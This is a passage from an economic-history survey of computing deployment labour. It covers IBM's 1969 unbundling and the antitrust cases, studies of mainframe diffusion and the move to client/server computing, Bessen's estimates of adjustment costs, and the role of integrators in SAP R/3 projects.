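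The decree also opened repairs to competition by requiring IBM to sell spare parts to owners and independent repair firms, and to train outside repairers for five years. IBM had to move its business of processing other companies' data into a separate subsidiary, the Service Bureau Corporation. However, the decree left systems engineering bundled with the machines. IBM had to extend to buyers the same free services it gave renters, except repairs, for which it could charge a reasonable price.

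In 1967 and 1968 Arch McGill, an IBM marketing executive, proposed charging for some software. Senior managers refused both times. They had no proof that software could be profitable, and customers who had to pay for it might buy fewer machines. Control Data, a rival manufacturer, sued IBM in December 1968. Humphrey recalled in InformIT's *An Interview with Watts Humphrey, Part 10* that IBM's lawyers considered bundling automatically illegal if a court found the company to be a monopoly. According to Grad, they also warned that customers who had received less help for the same rent might sue.

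That month Thomas Watson Jr., IBM's chief executive, set up a task force of more than 100 people to separate the prices. He hoped to prevent a government suit, but the Justice Department sued in January 1969. IBM announced its "unbundling" on June 23, and the new charges took effect on January 1, 1970. The table follows Grad's account.

| Part of the bundle | New arrangement | What followed |
|---|---|---|
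| Systems engineering | Separate charge | Customers balked at the price and service firms gained work |
| Custom programming | Separate contract | Competitors took much of the business |
| Courses | Separate charge | A small business for IBM |
| Field engineering | Separate division | Profitable |
| Applications and database software | 17 priced programs at first | CICS and IMS succeeded, but applications for large companies failed |
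| Operating systems | Still free until the late 1970s | Almost no competition on IBM mainframes |

In return, IBM cut hardware prices by 3%. Humphrey recalled that the press had predicted cuts of 40% to 50%. Luanne Johnson, who interviewed McGill for the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Arch McGill* (1985), found that commentators had put the cost of the free software and services at 10% to 15%. A customer renting a machine for $10,000 a month would save $300 a month, much less than the help was worth if those commentators were right. Customers who had used little help gained from the change, and heavy users probably paid more.

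Truth on the Market's *The Ghosts of Antitrust Past* (2020) argues that IBM would probably have unbundled without the government's case, because computer companies often bundle and unbundle products. Williams and McGill both described the decision as a legal one, and Williams thought IBM would otherwise have waited another five years. IBM started charging for operating systems in the late 1970s, after it came to see software as a business. Legal pressure may therefore have affected when IBM unbundled more than whether it did.

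### Who took over the work

IBM based its charges on an internal survey that wrongly found its systems engineers spent less than 5% of their effort on programming. McGill put the true figure at 50%. Grad agreed in 1985 but said 20% to 30% in the 2007 Computer History Museum interview. According to Grad, the engineers had lied about programming in the survey. Once the new charges took effect, customers refused to pay IBM's rates for routine programming, and independent firms took much of the work.

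Companies that wrote programs under contract or rented out computer time were already profitable in the 1960s, before unbundling. Haigh's *Software in the 1960s as Concept, Service, and Product* describes packaged applications as a small but important niche during that decade. Manufacturers' free software had nevertheless held these firms back, and unbundling let them compete for customers whom IBM now charged separately for help. The sequence resembles Stigler's account of functions passing to specialists as a market grows, although here the timing depended on a legal threat.

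IBM did poorly in applications. Smaller companies that could not afford to write their own programs would buy its insurance packages, but large insurers would not. IBM had 400 to 500 application developers after unbundling and about 100 by 1974. Later in the decade, salesmen of its smaller computers often sent buyers to a local reseller that could install an application, adapt it and train the staff. IBM kept the hardware sale and left much of the deployment labour to other firms.

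Among programs closer to the machine, IMS had successful competitors from Cullinane, Software AG and Cincom by 1985, but no rival had had much success against CICS. IBM had developed both programs with customers, so their origin in on-site work cannot explain the difference. Williams noted that IBM usually included both in its first proposal to a new customer, and that customers added rival databases later. Grad could think of no good technical reason why CICS had escaped competition.

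### Whether IBM's share depended on free engineers

IBM had roughly three-quarters of the US market for general-purpose computers in the late 1950s and about two-thirds in the mid-1960s, measured by the value of installed machines. Most estimates for the 1970s lie between 60% and 70%, so its share did not collapse after unbundling. Its net profit was about 13% of revenue in both 1969 and 1979. Two large rivals, General Electric and RCA, gave up making mainframes in 1970 and 1971, just as IBM began charging for its engineers' help.

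Competition grew, but mostly for other reasons. Several companies made disk drives and other equipment that worked with IBM's computers. From 1975 Amdahl, founded by a designer of IBM machines, sold processors that could run IBM's software. Grad thought that free operating systems had encouraged such copies, because a customer could get the software with one IBM machine and use it on other machines. *From Superminis to Supercomputers* (Greenstein 1996) describes how minicomputers also took over small tasks.

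Bundling alone cannot explain IBM's lead, because its main rivals included the same kinds of help in their prices. IBM may have provided that help better or more cheaply, because a branch with forty customers in one city could keep a banking specialist busy when a rival with only four could not. IBM also began with a large sales force and close relations with thousands of punched-card customers. The effects of these advantages are hard to separate, since including engineers in the price was more useful to a company that already had many customers.

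Leasing made it easier for a customer to leave a manufacturer, because a rented machine could be returned at fairly short notice. But the manufacturer had to pay for the machine at once and wait years for the rent to cover its price. IBM could finance new machines from the rent on old ones, whereas a fast-growing rival had to raise the money.

Compatibility better explains how IBM kept its lead than how it gained it. In 1964 IBM announced System/360, a range of computers of different sizes that could run the same programs. It already had most of the market by then, even though its earlier product lines were incompatible. After 1964 a customer could move to a larger IBM machine without rewriting its software, but moving to most other makers' machines could mean rewriting all of it. By 1970 the generation of computers introduced in 1965, most of them System/360s, made up more than 40% of mainframes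 in use, according to *Did Computer Technology Diffuse Quickly?* (Greenstein, 1994).

The Justice Department later also noted that a company with hundreds of old mainframe applications could not easily change platforms. Systems engineers had helped write some of these programs, and customers' own staff and outside firms had written others, but all of them tied the customer to the machines they ran on. IBM therefore did not need free help to keep its customers in the 1970s, as unbundling showed, though that help may have mattered a great deal in winning them earlier.

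In its 1969 case against IBM, the government alleged that the company had given away software services to maintain or increase its market share, according to the Department of Justice's *United States' Memorandum on the 1969 Case* (1995). If two customers paid the same rent but one received far more engineering help, that customer in effect got a hidden discount, and IBM could offer such discounts where it faced competition. The government also objected to the single price for hardware and software and to "fighting machines", products that IBM allegedly sold at unusually low profit to keep rivals out. It wanted the court to break up the company.

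IBM's economists, Franklin Fisher, John McGowan and Joen Greenwood, published their answer in *Folded, Spindled, and Mutilated* (1983). They defined the market more broadly to include suppliers of peripheral equipment, leasing companies and service firms, which put IBM's share at about a third by 1972. They thought bundling suited inexperienced customers who wanted one supplier to be responsible for making the whole system work. They also argued that new products kept disrupting prices and buyers' plans, so high profits at any given time were weak evidence of monopoly.

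William Baxter, the head of the department's antitrust division, dropped the case in January 1982, almost seven years after the trial began. He said IBM still had a very substantial market share but had obtained it legally, and he called the evidence of unlawful practices "very, very weak". His decision settled little about the effect of bundling, since free engineering could have been lawful and still helped IBM gain that share.

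### How quickly buyers took up new mainframes

Greenstein's 1994 study measured how fast better computers reached users between 1968 and 1983. It used annual estimates by the market research firm IDC of how many of each model American customers had installed, covering more than 350 models. Greenstein dated each model's technology from when any American customer first installed it. A model first installed in 1973 had a "technical age" of seven years in 1980, even for a customer who received it in 1978. The average technical age stayed above six years from 1975 onwards.

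Greenstein's second measure accounted for how much computers had improved. It used an index of the price of a given amount of computing power, which fell from 190.9 for new mainframes in 1968 to 16.3 in 1983. He gave each installed machine the index value for the year its model first appeared, averaged these values, and found when new machines had been at that level. In 1979 the average was 186.4, a level new machines had passed between 1968 and 1969, so the average was 10.7 years behind the best technology. The table shows this lag alongside that of the median machine.

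| Year | Lag of the average, in years | Lag of the median, in years |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 5.4 | 4 |
| 1973 | 7.6 | 7 |
| 1974 | 8.2 | 4 |
| 1979 | 10.7 | 7 |
| 1983 | 9.6 | 5 |

Greenstein concluded from the median that users were at most six to seven years behind. Very old machines raise the average, and he suspected that customers did not use them intensively, though IDC recorded only whether they were installed. But the median can change abruptly without users all modernizing at once, as it did in 1974, when it fell because the middle machine now belonged to a newer generation.

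On either measure, Greenstein considered the spread of new mainframes fast, since many earlier innovations took ten or twenty years to reach most of their users. This comparison favours computers, because studies of those innovations followed first-time adopters, while many mainframe buyers were replacing one computer with another. Still, the technology in use improved by 14.4% a year, almost as fast as the best available, which improved by 16.4%. Slow replacement of hardware was therefore unlikely to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity growth. The remaining explanations were software, learning and reorganization, which David had also emphasized.

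The study cannot isolate the effect of unbundling on this speed. The average lag was already growing before 1970, and Greenstein linked its growth to the end of a boom in first-time buying. He wrote in the 1996 study that by the late 1970s even the least experienced users understood what the most popular systems could do. Customers probably needed less of IBM's help by then, which fits the prediction that vendors do less of the work as a technology matures. Total labour may not have fallen, however. In another InformIT interview, Humphrey recalled charts from the early 1970s showing that customers were spending a growing share of their money on software, which took labour to write and maintain.

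### IBM's return to services

IBM settled Control Data's suit in 1973 by selling Control Data the Service Bureau Corporation and agreeing to stay out of the services business for six years. It returned to services on a large scale only when its hardware business was in trouble. In 1989 it agreed to build and run a data centre for the photography company Eastman Kodak, and in 1991 it set up a subsidiary to run other companies' computing.

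By then, networks of smaller, cheaper computers were displacing mainframes. IBM's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of its products and services, fell from about 55% in 1990 to less than 40% in 1993, when it lost $8.1 billion. Louis Gerstner, a former IBM customer who became chief executive that April, cancelled plans to break up the company. He thought large organizations would pay one company to make equipment from many suppliers, including IBM's competitors, work together.

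IBM's services revenue, excluding maintenance, grew from about $7 billion in 1992 to about $30 billion in 2001, or from 11% to 35% of total revenue. Some of this was deployment labour, but much of it came from running customers' computers year after year. The work was also less profitable than selling mainframes had been. In the 1960s, when computers were new to most customers and IBM's engineers wrote many of their programs, services were a small part of IBM's reported revenue. A high services share can therefore accompany a mature product as well as a new one.

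## The switch from mainframes to client/server computing

By the end of the 1980s, IBM's mainframe customers had an alternative, client/server computing, that was expected to be cheaper and easier to use. A mainframe is a central computer that runs nearly all of an organization's programs, and staff use it through terminals. Client/server computing divides the work between personal computers (the clients) and more powerful shared machines (the servers), linked by a network. For example, a payroll clerk's PC runs the data-entry screen and sends the entries to a server, which updates the personnel records. The arrival of client/server computing tested how firmly decades of deployment labour had tied customers to mainframes and the companies that made them.

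### Why experts expected a quick switch

Mainframes did valuable work, but people disliked using them. Staff needed training for each application, and only the computer department could change a program. Requests for new reports typically waited months. PCs were much easier to use, and the small processors inside servers offered computing power at a lower price. Around 1990, technologists thought designers could simply combine the best parts of mainframes and PCs. In 1991 the technology writer Stewart Alsop predicted that the last mainframe would be unplugged on 15 March 1996. He admitted his mistake in 2002, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Became of Mainframes?*. Mainframes still run much of the world's banking.

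The optimists overlooked most of the cost, since hardware had historically made up only a fifth to a quarter of a typical central computing budget. Early servers lacked basic programming tools and were less reliable and secure than mainframes. Most computer departments employed programmers who knew only mainframes, and people with expertise in the new systems were expensive to hire.

### How far customers had moved by 1994

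The best evidence on the switch comes from the 1996 study in which Greenstein and Bresnahan set out the idea of co-invention. They used annual surveys by the research firm Computer Intelligence Infocorp to follow 12,545 American computing sites that had a mainframe in 1989. The sample covered close to 60% of the country's users of large systems and included at least one site from nearly 90% of Fortune 500 companies.

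The study modelled three decisions: buying the first servers, building up substantial server capacity, and removing the last mainframe. Nobody agreed on what "client/server computing" meant, so the surveys could not measure its use directly, and the study inferred it from each site's hardware. The broad definition of a server covered every minicomputer and workstation under the computer department's control, while the narrow one generally covered only machines whose software suggested that they worked as servers. The table gives the share of sites that had taken each step by the end of 1994.

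| Step | Broad definition | Narrow definition |
|---|---|---|
| Started buying servers | 60% | 42% |
| Added servers able to run five million instructions per second | 43% | 28% |
| Removed the last mainframe | 15% | 15% |

About 2,500 sites dropped out of the surveys. The table counts them as having taken no later steps, so the true shares may be somewhat higher.

Total mainframe capacity was still growing in 1994, though more slowly than before. Many sites put new applications on servers and kept the old ones on mainframes. Most new server capacity went to sites that already had servers, which shows how long sites took to move from a first trial to heavy use.

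### Which sites moved late

Greenstein and Bresnahan compared seven explanations for the differences between sites. They could not measure complexity or vendor ties directly, so they used stand-ins, mostly based on the 30 or so programs each site named as its most important in 1989.

| Explanation | Stand-in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Complex sites have most to gain, so they move first | Database tools, communications software and programs written in-house | Complex sites moved later |
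| Complex sites face the highest co-invention costs, so they move last | The same | Supported |
| Large sites must wait for larger servers | Power and number of mainframes | Little effect |
| Vendors have locked customers in | Share of bought software that came from the mainframe's maker | Slower to start, but not clearly slower to finish |
| Software firms rewrite products for large markets first | Independent firms' software that ran on only one kind of mainframe | Slower to remove the last mainframe |
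| Computer departments resist change | Share of programs written in-house | Complex sites started later but finished no later |
| Unusual in-house programs take time to rewrite | The same | The same pattern, which fits this explanation better |

In the paper's model, increasing a site characteristic by Δx multiplies the expected time before the site takes a given step by e^(bΔx), where b is the characteristic's estimated effect. At sites with complex applications, the b of in-house software for buying the first server was 0.59 under the broad definition and 0.39 under the narrow one. If such a site had written 25 percentage points more of its software itself, its expected wait was therefore 10% to 16% longer. At sites with simple applications, b was 0.10 and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

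In-house software did not delay the removal of the last mainframe, even at complex sites. A computer department protecting its position would presumably have resisted that final step too. The paper therefore weakly favours the explanation that programmers needed time to work out how to rewrite their own applications before they could go ahead. But the pattern would also fit a department that resisted at first and lost.

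Scientific and engineering sites moved first. If a quarter of a site's programs were scientific, its expected wait before buying a server was about 13% shorter than if those programs had been basic system software. The expected wait differed by more than 25% between such a site and one that relied on standard business applications or on complex programs of its own. An engineer can often move a calculation to another machine without changing anyone else's job, but a bank cannot shut down the cash-machine network its customers use while programmers replace it.

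Industries differed in the same way. About 20% of sites were in industries ready to move quickly, such as oil, chemicals and electrical equipment, while about 45% were in slow ones, including banking, insurance, and state and local government. Greenstein and Bresnahan thought the slow industries had the most to gain in the long run. If so, the early movers' experience was of limited use to the customers who still had the hardest work to do.

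The evidence on whether switching got easier is mixed. To reduce risk, many sites ran the old and new systems side by side at first, which meant paying for both. In estimates that allow for other differences, sites became more likely to cut mainframe capacity in the same year as they added servers, instead of a year later. But in the raw counts, the share of these switches in which the cut came a year later rose from less than a quarter in 1988–90 to about half in 1992–94. This may be because more complicated sites switched later, but the counts make it hard to be confident that deployment labour per customer was falling.

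### Tied to the technology or to the vendor

Sites with a lot of software from their mainframe's maker started the switch later, and sites whose software already ran on several makers' machines started earliest. But close ties to the maker had no clear effect on when a site removed its last mainframe. The delay at that stage came from independent firms' software that ran on only one kind of mainframe. Many of these firms served markets too small to justify rewriting their products, whereas the mainframe makers rewrote their most important ones. Greenstein and Bresnahan therefore rejected vendor lock-in as the main cause of delay, although they accepted that customers had made investments specific to their vendors.

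Deployment labour can slow a customer's switch to new technology even when it doesn't favour the current vendor. Suppose moving an insurer's claims system from an IBM mainframe to servers would cost $6 million in rewriting, testing and retraining. If the cost is the same whether the insurer buys the servers from IBM or Sun Microsystems, it discourages the insurer from leaving the mainframe but gives IBM no advantage in selling the replacement.

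IBM would still benefit while the insurer waited. If servers would save $1 million a year and the insurer wanted to recover the $6 million cost of switching within five years, it would stay with the mainframe. IBM could then charge it up to $200,000 a year more before switching became worthwhile. A vendor can profit in this way from work that the customer's own programmers did, so vendors may have gained from the delay even if lock-in did not cause it.

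The study provides much weaker evidence about vendors' engineers. The surveys recorded machines and programs, but not who installed them or how many days those people worked. IBM's systems engineers helped write many customers' programs in the 1960s, and the customers' own staff may have maintained those programs ever since, so the share of software a site bought from IBM is a poor guide to how much of this help it received. If vendors sent most of their engineers to the most complex sites, the estimated effect of complexity also includes any effect of the engineers.

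The models also did not separate servers by maker, so a site that replaced an IBM mainframe with IBM servers counted as having switched, just like one that left IBM altogether. The results are therefore better evidence about loyalty to mainframes than about loyalty to IBM.

Greenstein and Bresnahan argued that IBM had built its strong position by inventing in the laboratory while supporting its customers' co-invention, and that other sellers could earn good returns by providing similar support. They thought a monopoly unlikely because software companies, integrators and consultancies were already competing to do this for client/server systems. On this view, a vendor that helps customers can win a large share of the market only if few others can provide the help.

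### Objections to the 1996 study

David Brownstone and Kenneth Flamm, the economists who commented on the study, both objected that it had no data on prices. Brownstone suspected that servers and their software were getting cheaper relative to mainframes, which would have sped up switching anyway. Greenstein and Bresnahan's model let servers become more attractive over time, and they pointed out that hardware was a small part of the total cost. A general fall in prices would also not explain why banks moved later than oil companies, but selective discounts might. If mainframe makers cut prices most for their largest and most complex customers, the resulting delay would look like the effect of co-invention costs.

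Flamm doubted that client/server computing was a distinct technology that arrived in 1989. Work had been moving from mainframes to smaller computers for more than twenty years, mostly outside the central computer departments that the surveys covered. The study left out PCs used as servers, and it counted companies as having switched if they had handed their mainframe work to an outside contractor. Flamm also questioned whether communications software was a sign of complexity, since nobody had measured complexity or adjustment costs directly.

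Brownstone found the evidence for co-invention costs compelling but did not think it showed a market failure. Changing the organization takes resources, and a company that expects better tools next year has good reason to wait. A slow switch may be the right choice for the customer, even if it disappoints the technology's sellers.

### Buyers who waited and buyers who left

Mainframe makers' sales and profits fell sharply before many customers had moved any important work to servers. *The Competitive Crash in Large-Scale Commercial Computing* (Bresnahan and Greenstein, 1994) investigates why, using data on more than 10,000 sites in each of two periods, 1984–86 and 1989–91. Between these periods, the share of sites that made a lasting increase in mainframe processing power fell from 33% to 25%, and the share that added mainframes and kept them fell from 8% to 5%. The share that reduced capacity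 barely changed.

Most of the missing customers had therefore postponed a purchase and kept the mainframes they had. The recession of the early 1990s was part of the reason, but even after allowing for it, the authors estimated that more than 1,400 mainframe projects nationwide had not gone ahead. Buyers were waiting for client/server computing, and the delay damaged its rivals even though few buyers could use the new technology yet.

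Scientific sites cut their purchases most, while sites running large databases on powerful mainframes tended to keep buying. Because the customers who valued mainframes most had stayed, the makers lost sales but could still charge high prices. The price of a given amount of mainframe performance kept falling at about its earlier rate, not faster as one would expect in a price war. However, the data end in 1991, and IBM's gross margin shrank over the next two years, so this pricing power may not have lasted. The margin is imperfect evidence because it covered all of IBM's products.

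The 1994 paper also found little evidence of vendor lock-in. But sites that used the mainframe maker's own communications software seemed more inclined to keep buying, though the effect was not statistically significant. The paper suggested that some customers with close ties to a vendor might be willing to leave mainframes because they expected to move to the same vendor's client/server products. Neither study would detect this form of lock-in.

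Bresnahan and Greenstein had earlier estimated that about four-fifths of the cost of a large computing project could not be recovered. They based this on how far demand had to fall before a site cut capacity, compared with how far it had to rise before the site expanded. Installation and local programming made up at most about a third of the visible budget. The two researchers attributed the rest of the unrecoverable cost to disruption and changes in business practice, which they thought cost about as much as the programming.

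Their figures imply a larger sum. Suppose a project needs $1 million of programming and $2 million of hardware and software that the customer could resell or stop renting. For four-fifths of the total cost to be unrecoverable, disruption and reorganization must cost $7 million, seven times the programming cost. This fits Bresnahan's later estimate that business invention costs roughly three to ten times as much as technical invention. The four-fifths figure is an indirect estimate, so the calculation supports only the broad point that a customer may never be billed for its largest cost.

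### Adjustment costs across manufacturing

In *Technology Adoption Costs and Productivity Growth*, Bessen (2003) looked for such hidden costs across American manufacturing. He defined capital adjustment costs as the output a company gives up while it learns to use new equipment and reorganizes around it. He estimated that these costs rose from about 3% of manufacturing output in 1974 to about 7% in 1983, as investment shifted towards information technology.

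Nobody records this lost output, so Bessen inferred it from productivity. If c is the share of output lost, measured productivity growth equals true growth minus the yearly change in c. He assumed that c was proportional to investment divided by the capital stock. Using data on 458 industries, he found that measured productivity grew more slowly after investment had risen. The implied cost per dollar of investment rose from 35 cents in 1961–73 to 79 cents in 1974–83. The estimated annual loss rose from 2.4% of output in 1973 to 6.5% in 1983 and 7.1% in 1986.

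Official figures count deployment labour as a cost but leave out the know-how and new routines it creates. When Bessen included these as investment, estimated productivity growth for 1974–83 rose from 0.52% a year to 0.98%. Economy-wide adjustment costs were therefore growing as information technology spread from one industry to the next, and would not have peaked with the first adopters.

To link the rise to computers, he used a second set of data on 19 broad industries. When information technology's share of an industry's capital rose, measured productivity growth fell the following year. From this he calculated a cost per dollar of investment of 37 cents in the earlier period and 72 cents in the later one, close to his main estimates.

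These estimates are fragile, however. The equation behind the annual figures explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity growth, and it assumed a steady rise from 1974 to 1986, so the smooth path is partly a result of that assumption. The main estimates lose statistical significance after 1988. The link to information technology also disappeared in one version of the test, when Bessen allowed for influences that affected every industry in the same year. Energy prices and regulation also changed in the 1970s, though he argued that neither could account for so large an increase. The economist Diego Comin concluded that all the major results were unfounded, but Bessen disputed this in *IT Adoption Costs and Productivity* (2003).

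Even if the estimates are right, they measure something broader than deployment labour. They cover all kinds of new equipment, and they include output lost to confusion and slow learning as well as the time people spent installing it. They also omit costs that arise outside the company, so they may miss some of what manufacturers paid consultants and integrators. The sharp rise came before client/server computing spread, and the main estimates for the years when it spread are too imprecise to show how these costs changed. The data also do not distinguish work by a vendor's engineers from work by the manufacturer's own staff.

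## Enterprise resource planning software and its integrators

Many companies that moved to client/server computing bought enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, a package of connected programs that handles accounting, purchasing, stock, production, sales and personnel. The most widely adopted package was R/3, which the German company SAP released in the early 1990s. R/3 took a lot of labour to deploy, and SAP left most of that work to systems integrators, so the vendor's share was fairly small.

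### Why a standard package needed so much work

Before ERP, departments often ran separate homegrown systems, which *ERP Overview* calls "information islands". The programs in an ERP system share one set of records. When a salesperson enters an order, the software can check the customer's credit, change the production plan and issue the invoice, as Hitt, Wu and Zhou explain in *Investment in Enterprise Resource Planning* (2002).

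Shared records are useful only if departments agree on what they mean. If two factories use different codes for the same part, somebody has to choose one. Installers therefore compare how the company works with the processes built into the software, and settle each difference. Many can be settled by configuration, which means choosing among the package's settings, such as who may approve a purchase. Where no setting fits, the company must change its own process or pay programmers to write an addition, which may need reworking whenever SAP releases a new version. The head of Allied Waste, which abandoned its R/3 project, complained that SAP expected customers to change their business to suit the software.

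The accounting firm Deloitte & Touche described its typical project in INPUT's *An Analysis of the Key Suppliers of SAP Related Services* (1994). Its consultants and the customer's staff spent 4 to 6 weeks setting the project's scope, 4 to 8 weeks describing existing processes and 12 to 18 weeks redesigning them. They then spent 20 to 28 weeks building a prototype and 12 to 20 weeks on a pilot and the full installation. The work before the prototype therefore took about two-fifths of the total time.

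### One project and its costs

Analog Devices, a Massachusetts chip maker, began its R/3 project in 1993 because it was losing military business and wanted to sell to makers of mobile phones and computers. Those customers expected reliable delivery dates, but Analog's sales staff could only guess when products would ship. The company had eight central computers running 11 separate databases of bills to pay, according to Datamation's *Best practices in IT restructuring and management* (1999).

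One team installed R/3 for orders and another for finance. The order team had 42 employees and consultants at its peak, half of them full-time, and the accounting firm Price Waterhouse was the main outside contractor. The company decided not to alter R/3's code, to avoid trouble with later upgrades. The team instead wrote separate programs for functions the company needed that the early version lacked, and linked them to R/3. SAP's first releases were not ready for daily use, so in 1994 the team switched to a newer one. American sites started using the order system in February 1995, and sites in Asia followed two years later.

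To save money, SAP and the contractors trained only the project team. Its members trained a local expert at each site, who then trained everyone else.

The project cost $21 million, 15% more than planned. Software and consulting fees came to $9.5 million, and consulting cost more than hardware and software combined. Analysts separately estimated indirect costs of $8 million, which included time spent by executives and operating staff. The published figures do not break down the total further, but two other sources give more detail.

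Hitt and his co-authors put the cost of a typical ERP installation at about $15 million and gave the share that usually went to each kind of spending. Computerworld reported average costs that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson had presented for a software project about the size of Analog Devices', but it did not say whether the software was R/3. His figures add up to $20.8 million, though the stated total was $20.5 million.

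| Cost | Typical ERP installation | Brynjolfsson's software project |
|---|---|---|
| Software | $2.4 million (16%) | $3.2 million (15%) |
| Hardware | $2.1 million (14%) | $0.8 million (4%) |
| Consulting, including process redesign | $9.0 million (60%) | $9.3 million (45%) |
| Training and staff | $1.5 million (10%) | $7.5 million (36%) |

For each dollar of software, customers spent $4.40 on labour in the first breakdown and about $5.25 in the second. The breakdowns differ mainly in how much they allow for the customer's own staff, and the lower figure is probably too low. INPUT's *Evaluation of SAP Services Providers in the U.S* (1997) surveyed 78 American organizations that used SAP's software. A typical project employed 25 of the customer's people and 15 outsiders, and the average time from business case to live use was 20 months.

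If all 40 people had worked 20 days a month throughout, the project would have taken 16,000 engineer-days, including 10,000 from the customer's staff. Teams were probably smaller at the start, so the true figures may be closer to half. But even 5,000 days of staff time at $400 a day would have cost $2 million, more than staff and training combined in the first breakdown.

Some of this spending bought lasting assets, such as a redesigned order process. *Intangible Assets* (Hitt, Yang and Brynjolfsson, 2002) treats skills and organizational processes as assets that a company needs alongside its machines and workers.

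### Why SAP left the work to integrators

SAP could hardly have hired enough people to install R/3 on its own. Its annual sales grew from less than $500 million in 1992 to about $3.3 billion in 1997 (Davenport, 1998, *Putting the Enterprise into the Enterprise System*). In 1995 it had just under 7,000 employees in total, according to its own history. Andersen Consulting, the integrator now called Accenture, had about 800 experienced SAP consultants in late 1994 and planned to train another 1,100 in the United States within eight months.

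SAP trained and certified these firms as partners, and they helped it find customers. When INPUT asked users where they had first heard of SAP, the most common answer was a consultant. The partners had good reason to recommend R/3, since a typical customer spent $3.75 on consulting for every dollar on licences. Their interests could conflict with the customer's. Most contracts that users rated in INPUT's survey charged for time and materials, so a longer project brought the integrator more revenue.

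SAP still employed many consultants of its own. At the end of 1998, about 46% of its staff worked in consulting, support and training, according to its annual report to American regulators, *Form 20-F* (1999). Its consulting revenue grew by 75.3% that year, compared with 28.3% for licences and maintenance. SAP's services could expand without taking over the market because the integrators were also growing.

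SAP received roughly 21% of its customers' consulting spending in 1999, if they spent the typical $3.75 on consulting per dollar of licences. According to Tech Monitor, SAP earned €1.55 billion from consulting and €1.93 billion from licences that year, or 80 cents of consulting per licence dollar. The same calculation for 2000 gives 18%. SAP's true share was probably somewhat higher, because some licence revenue came from existing customers who were adding users and did not need a full new project. Its share of all deployment labour would be lower, because that includes work by the customers' own staff.

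The table shows how SAP's revenue changed. The 2000 figures are from Tech Monitor, with total revenue calculated from SAP's operating costs and profit margin. The 2002 figures are from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Pie Charts of Customer Analysis*, and the 2008 and 2020 figures are from SAP's annual reports.

| Year | Licences | Maintenance and support | Cloud subscriptions | Consulting and training |
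|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 39% | about 28%, including other revenue | not separate | 33% |
| 2002 | 31% | 32% | not separate | 36% |
| 2008 | 31% | about 43%, including subscriptions and other revenue | not separate | 26% |
| 2020 | 13% | 42% | 30% | at most 15% |

Services became a much smaller part of SAP's revenue after 2002, but this is weak evidence that installation became easier. In 1998, 98% of SAP's customers bought maintenance, and total revenue from these yearly fees grew as SAP added customers. That growth could have reduced services' share even if installation was no easier.

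### Performance during and after installation

Hitt, Wu and Zhou tested whether companies benefited from all this spending. SAP gave them its record of American R/3 sales from 1986 to 1998, including the date each site started using the software. They matched these records to the accounts of publicly traded companies and found about 350 that had adopted R/3. They then compared adopters with other companies, allowing for industry, year, and the amount of capital and labour each used.

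Companies that adopted R/3 were 2% to 4% more productive, and their market value was about 13% higher relative to their assets. However, well-run companies may have been more likely to buy R/3 in the first place. To reduce this problem, the researchers also compared adopters with themselves before, during and after installation. They had expected performance to drop during installation, when staff were busy and routines were changing.

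Productivity, measured by value added, was instead 3.6% higher during installation than before it, then fell by 4.7% once the project was complete, leaving it 1.1% below where it had started. None of these changes was statistically significant. When the analysis controlled for how much computer equipment each company had, using a smaller sample, the drop after completion was 6.9% and was significant. Stock market value rose by 6.3% at the start of the project and by another 1.6% at the end, though this evidence was also weak.

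The paper suggests that parts of the system were in use before the whole project was complete, and that companies had already begun to cut stocks and simplify purchasing. The data contained few observations from after completion, so the later drop could be the start of a lasting loss or a short adjustment. Investors seem to have expected a gain. Companies that installed every group of modules did slightly worse than those that left out project management, which may mean that the last part of an integration costs more than it is worth.

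These averages include some expensive failures. Hershey, the American chocolate maker, installed R/3 together with software from two other suppliers. The project ran three months late, so the company switched to the new system in the summer of 1999, just before its busy Halloween season. It struggled to fill orders and partly blamed the late installation for earnings 10% below expectations. The immediate cause was the timing, since the company would have lost far fewer sales from the same faults in a quiet month.

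The case of FoxMeyer, a drug wholesaler with sales of $7 billion, is more famous but less clear. It planned to spend $65 million on its R/3 project, with Andersen Consulting as integrator. After FoxMeyer went bankrupt in 1996, its trustee claimed that R/3 had failed to work properly and demanded more than $500 million from SAP, which denied the claims. FoxMeyer had also cut its prices to win a large contract and was automating a warehouse at the same time, so the software was probably not the only cause of the bankruptcy.

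Estimates of how often ERP projects ended late or over budget differ widely. Hitt and his co-authors cited an estimate of at least 90%. In INPUT's survey, 64% of respondents said they had met or beaten their schedule, and 56% their budget. INPUT interviewed mostly computer managers, many of whom were judging their own work.

### One concentrated market and one open one

SAP came to lead the ERP market even though other firms did most of the installation. Hitt and his co-authors put SAP's share among large companies at more than 75%. In 1998, its profit before tax was 23% of revenue, although much of that revenue came from consulting, which usually has lower margins than software. This counts against the prediction that heavy deployment labour is an early sign of commoditization, because SAP's product was still very profitable after integrators had taken over the work.

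Some of the labour tied customers to SAP, because the settings, added programs and staff training worked only with its software. SAP may also have benefited from the supply of trained consultants, even though it did not own their skills. A company choosing a package in 1997 could expect to find more people who knew R/3 than a small rival's product, and each new R/3 customer gave consultants another reason to learn it.

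Acquisitions also concentrated the market. INPUT named SAP, Oracle, PeopleSoft and Baan as the four leading sellers in 1997. In 2004 the Justice Department tried to stop Oracle from buying PeopleSoft, arguing that only those two companies and SAP could meet large organizations' needs for certain financial and personnel software. A federal court rejected this definition of the market, and Oracle completed the purchase the following year. By 2008, SAP held 32.8% of the market for what it called core enterprise applications, Oracle 17.5% and Microsoft 3.5%. Their combined share had risen by almost six percentage points in a year.

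These shares are not directly comparable with the earlier 75%, because they cover more kinds of software and smaller customers. An even broader definition makes the market look fragmented. The research firm Apps Run the World estimated that Oracle narrowly overtook SAP in ERP revenue in 2024, with each company holding less than 7% of the market. Most of the sellers it counts do not compete for multinationals' business, so this figure understates SAP's position with its largest customers.

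The services market was more open. INPUT estimated that Andersen Consulting had 17% of R/3 work in 1994 and Deloitte had 7%. Of the 23 projects in INPUT's sample that used outside firms, eight hired more than one. By 1997, partners included accounting firms, computer makers such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, and specialist consultancies. INPUT called the market highly competitive and estimated that SAP-related services in the United States were worth well over $1 billion in 1996 and could reach $4 billion by 2001.

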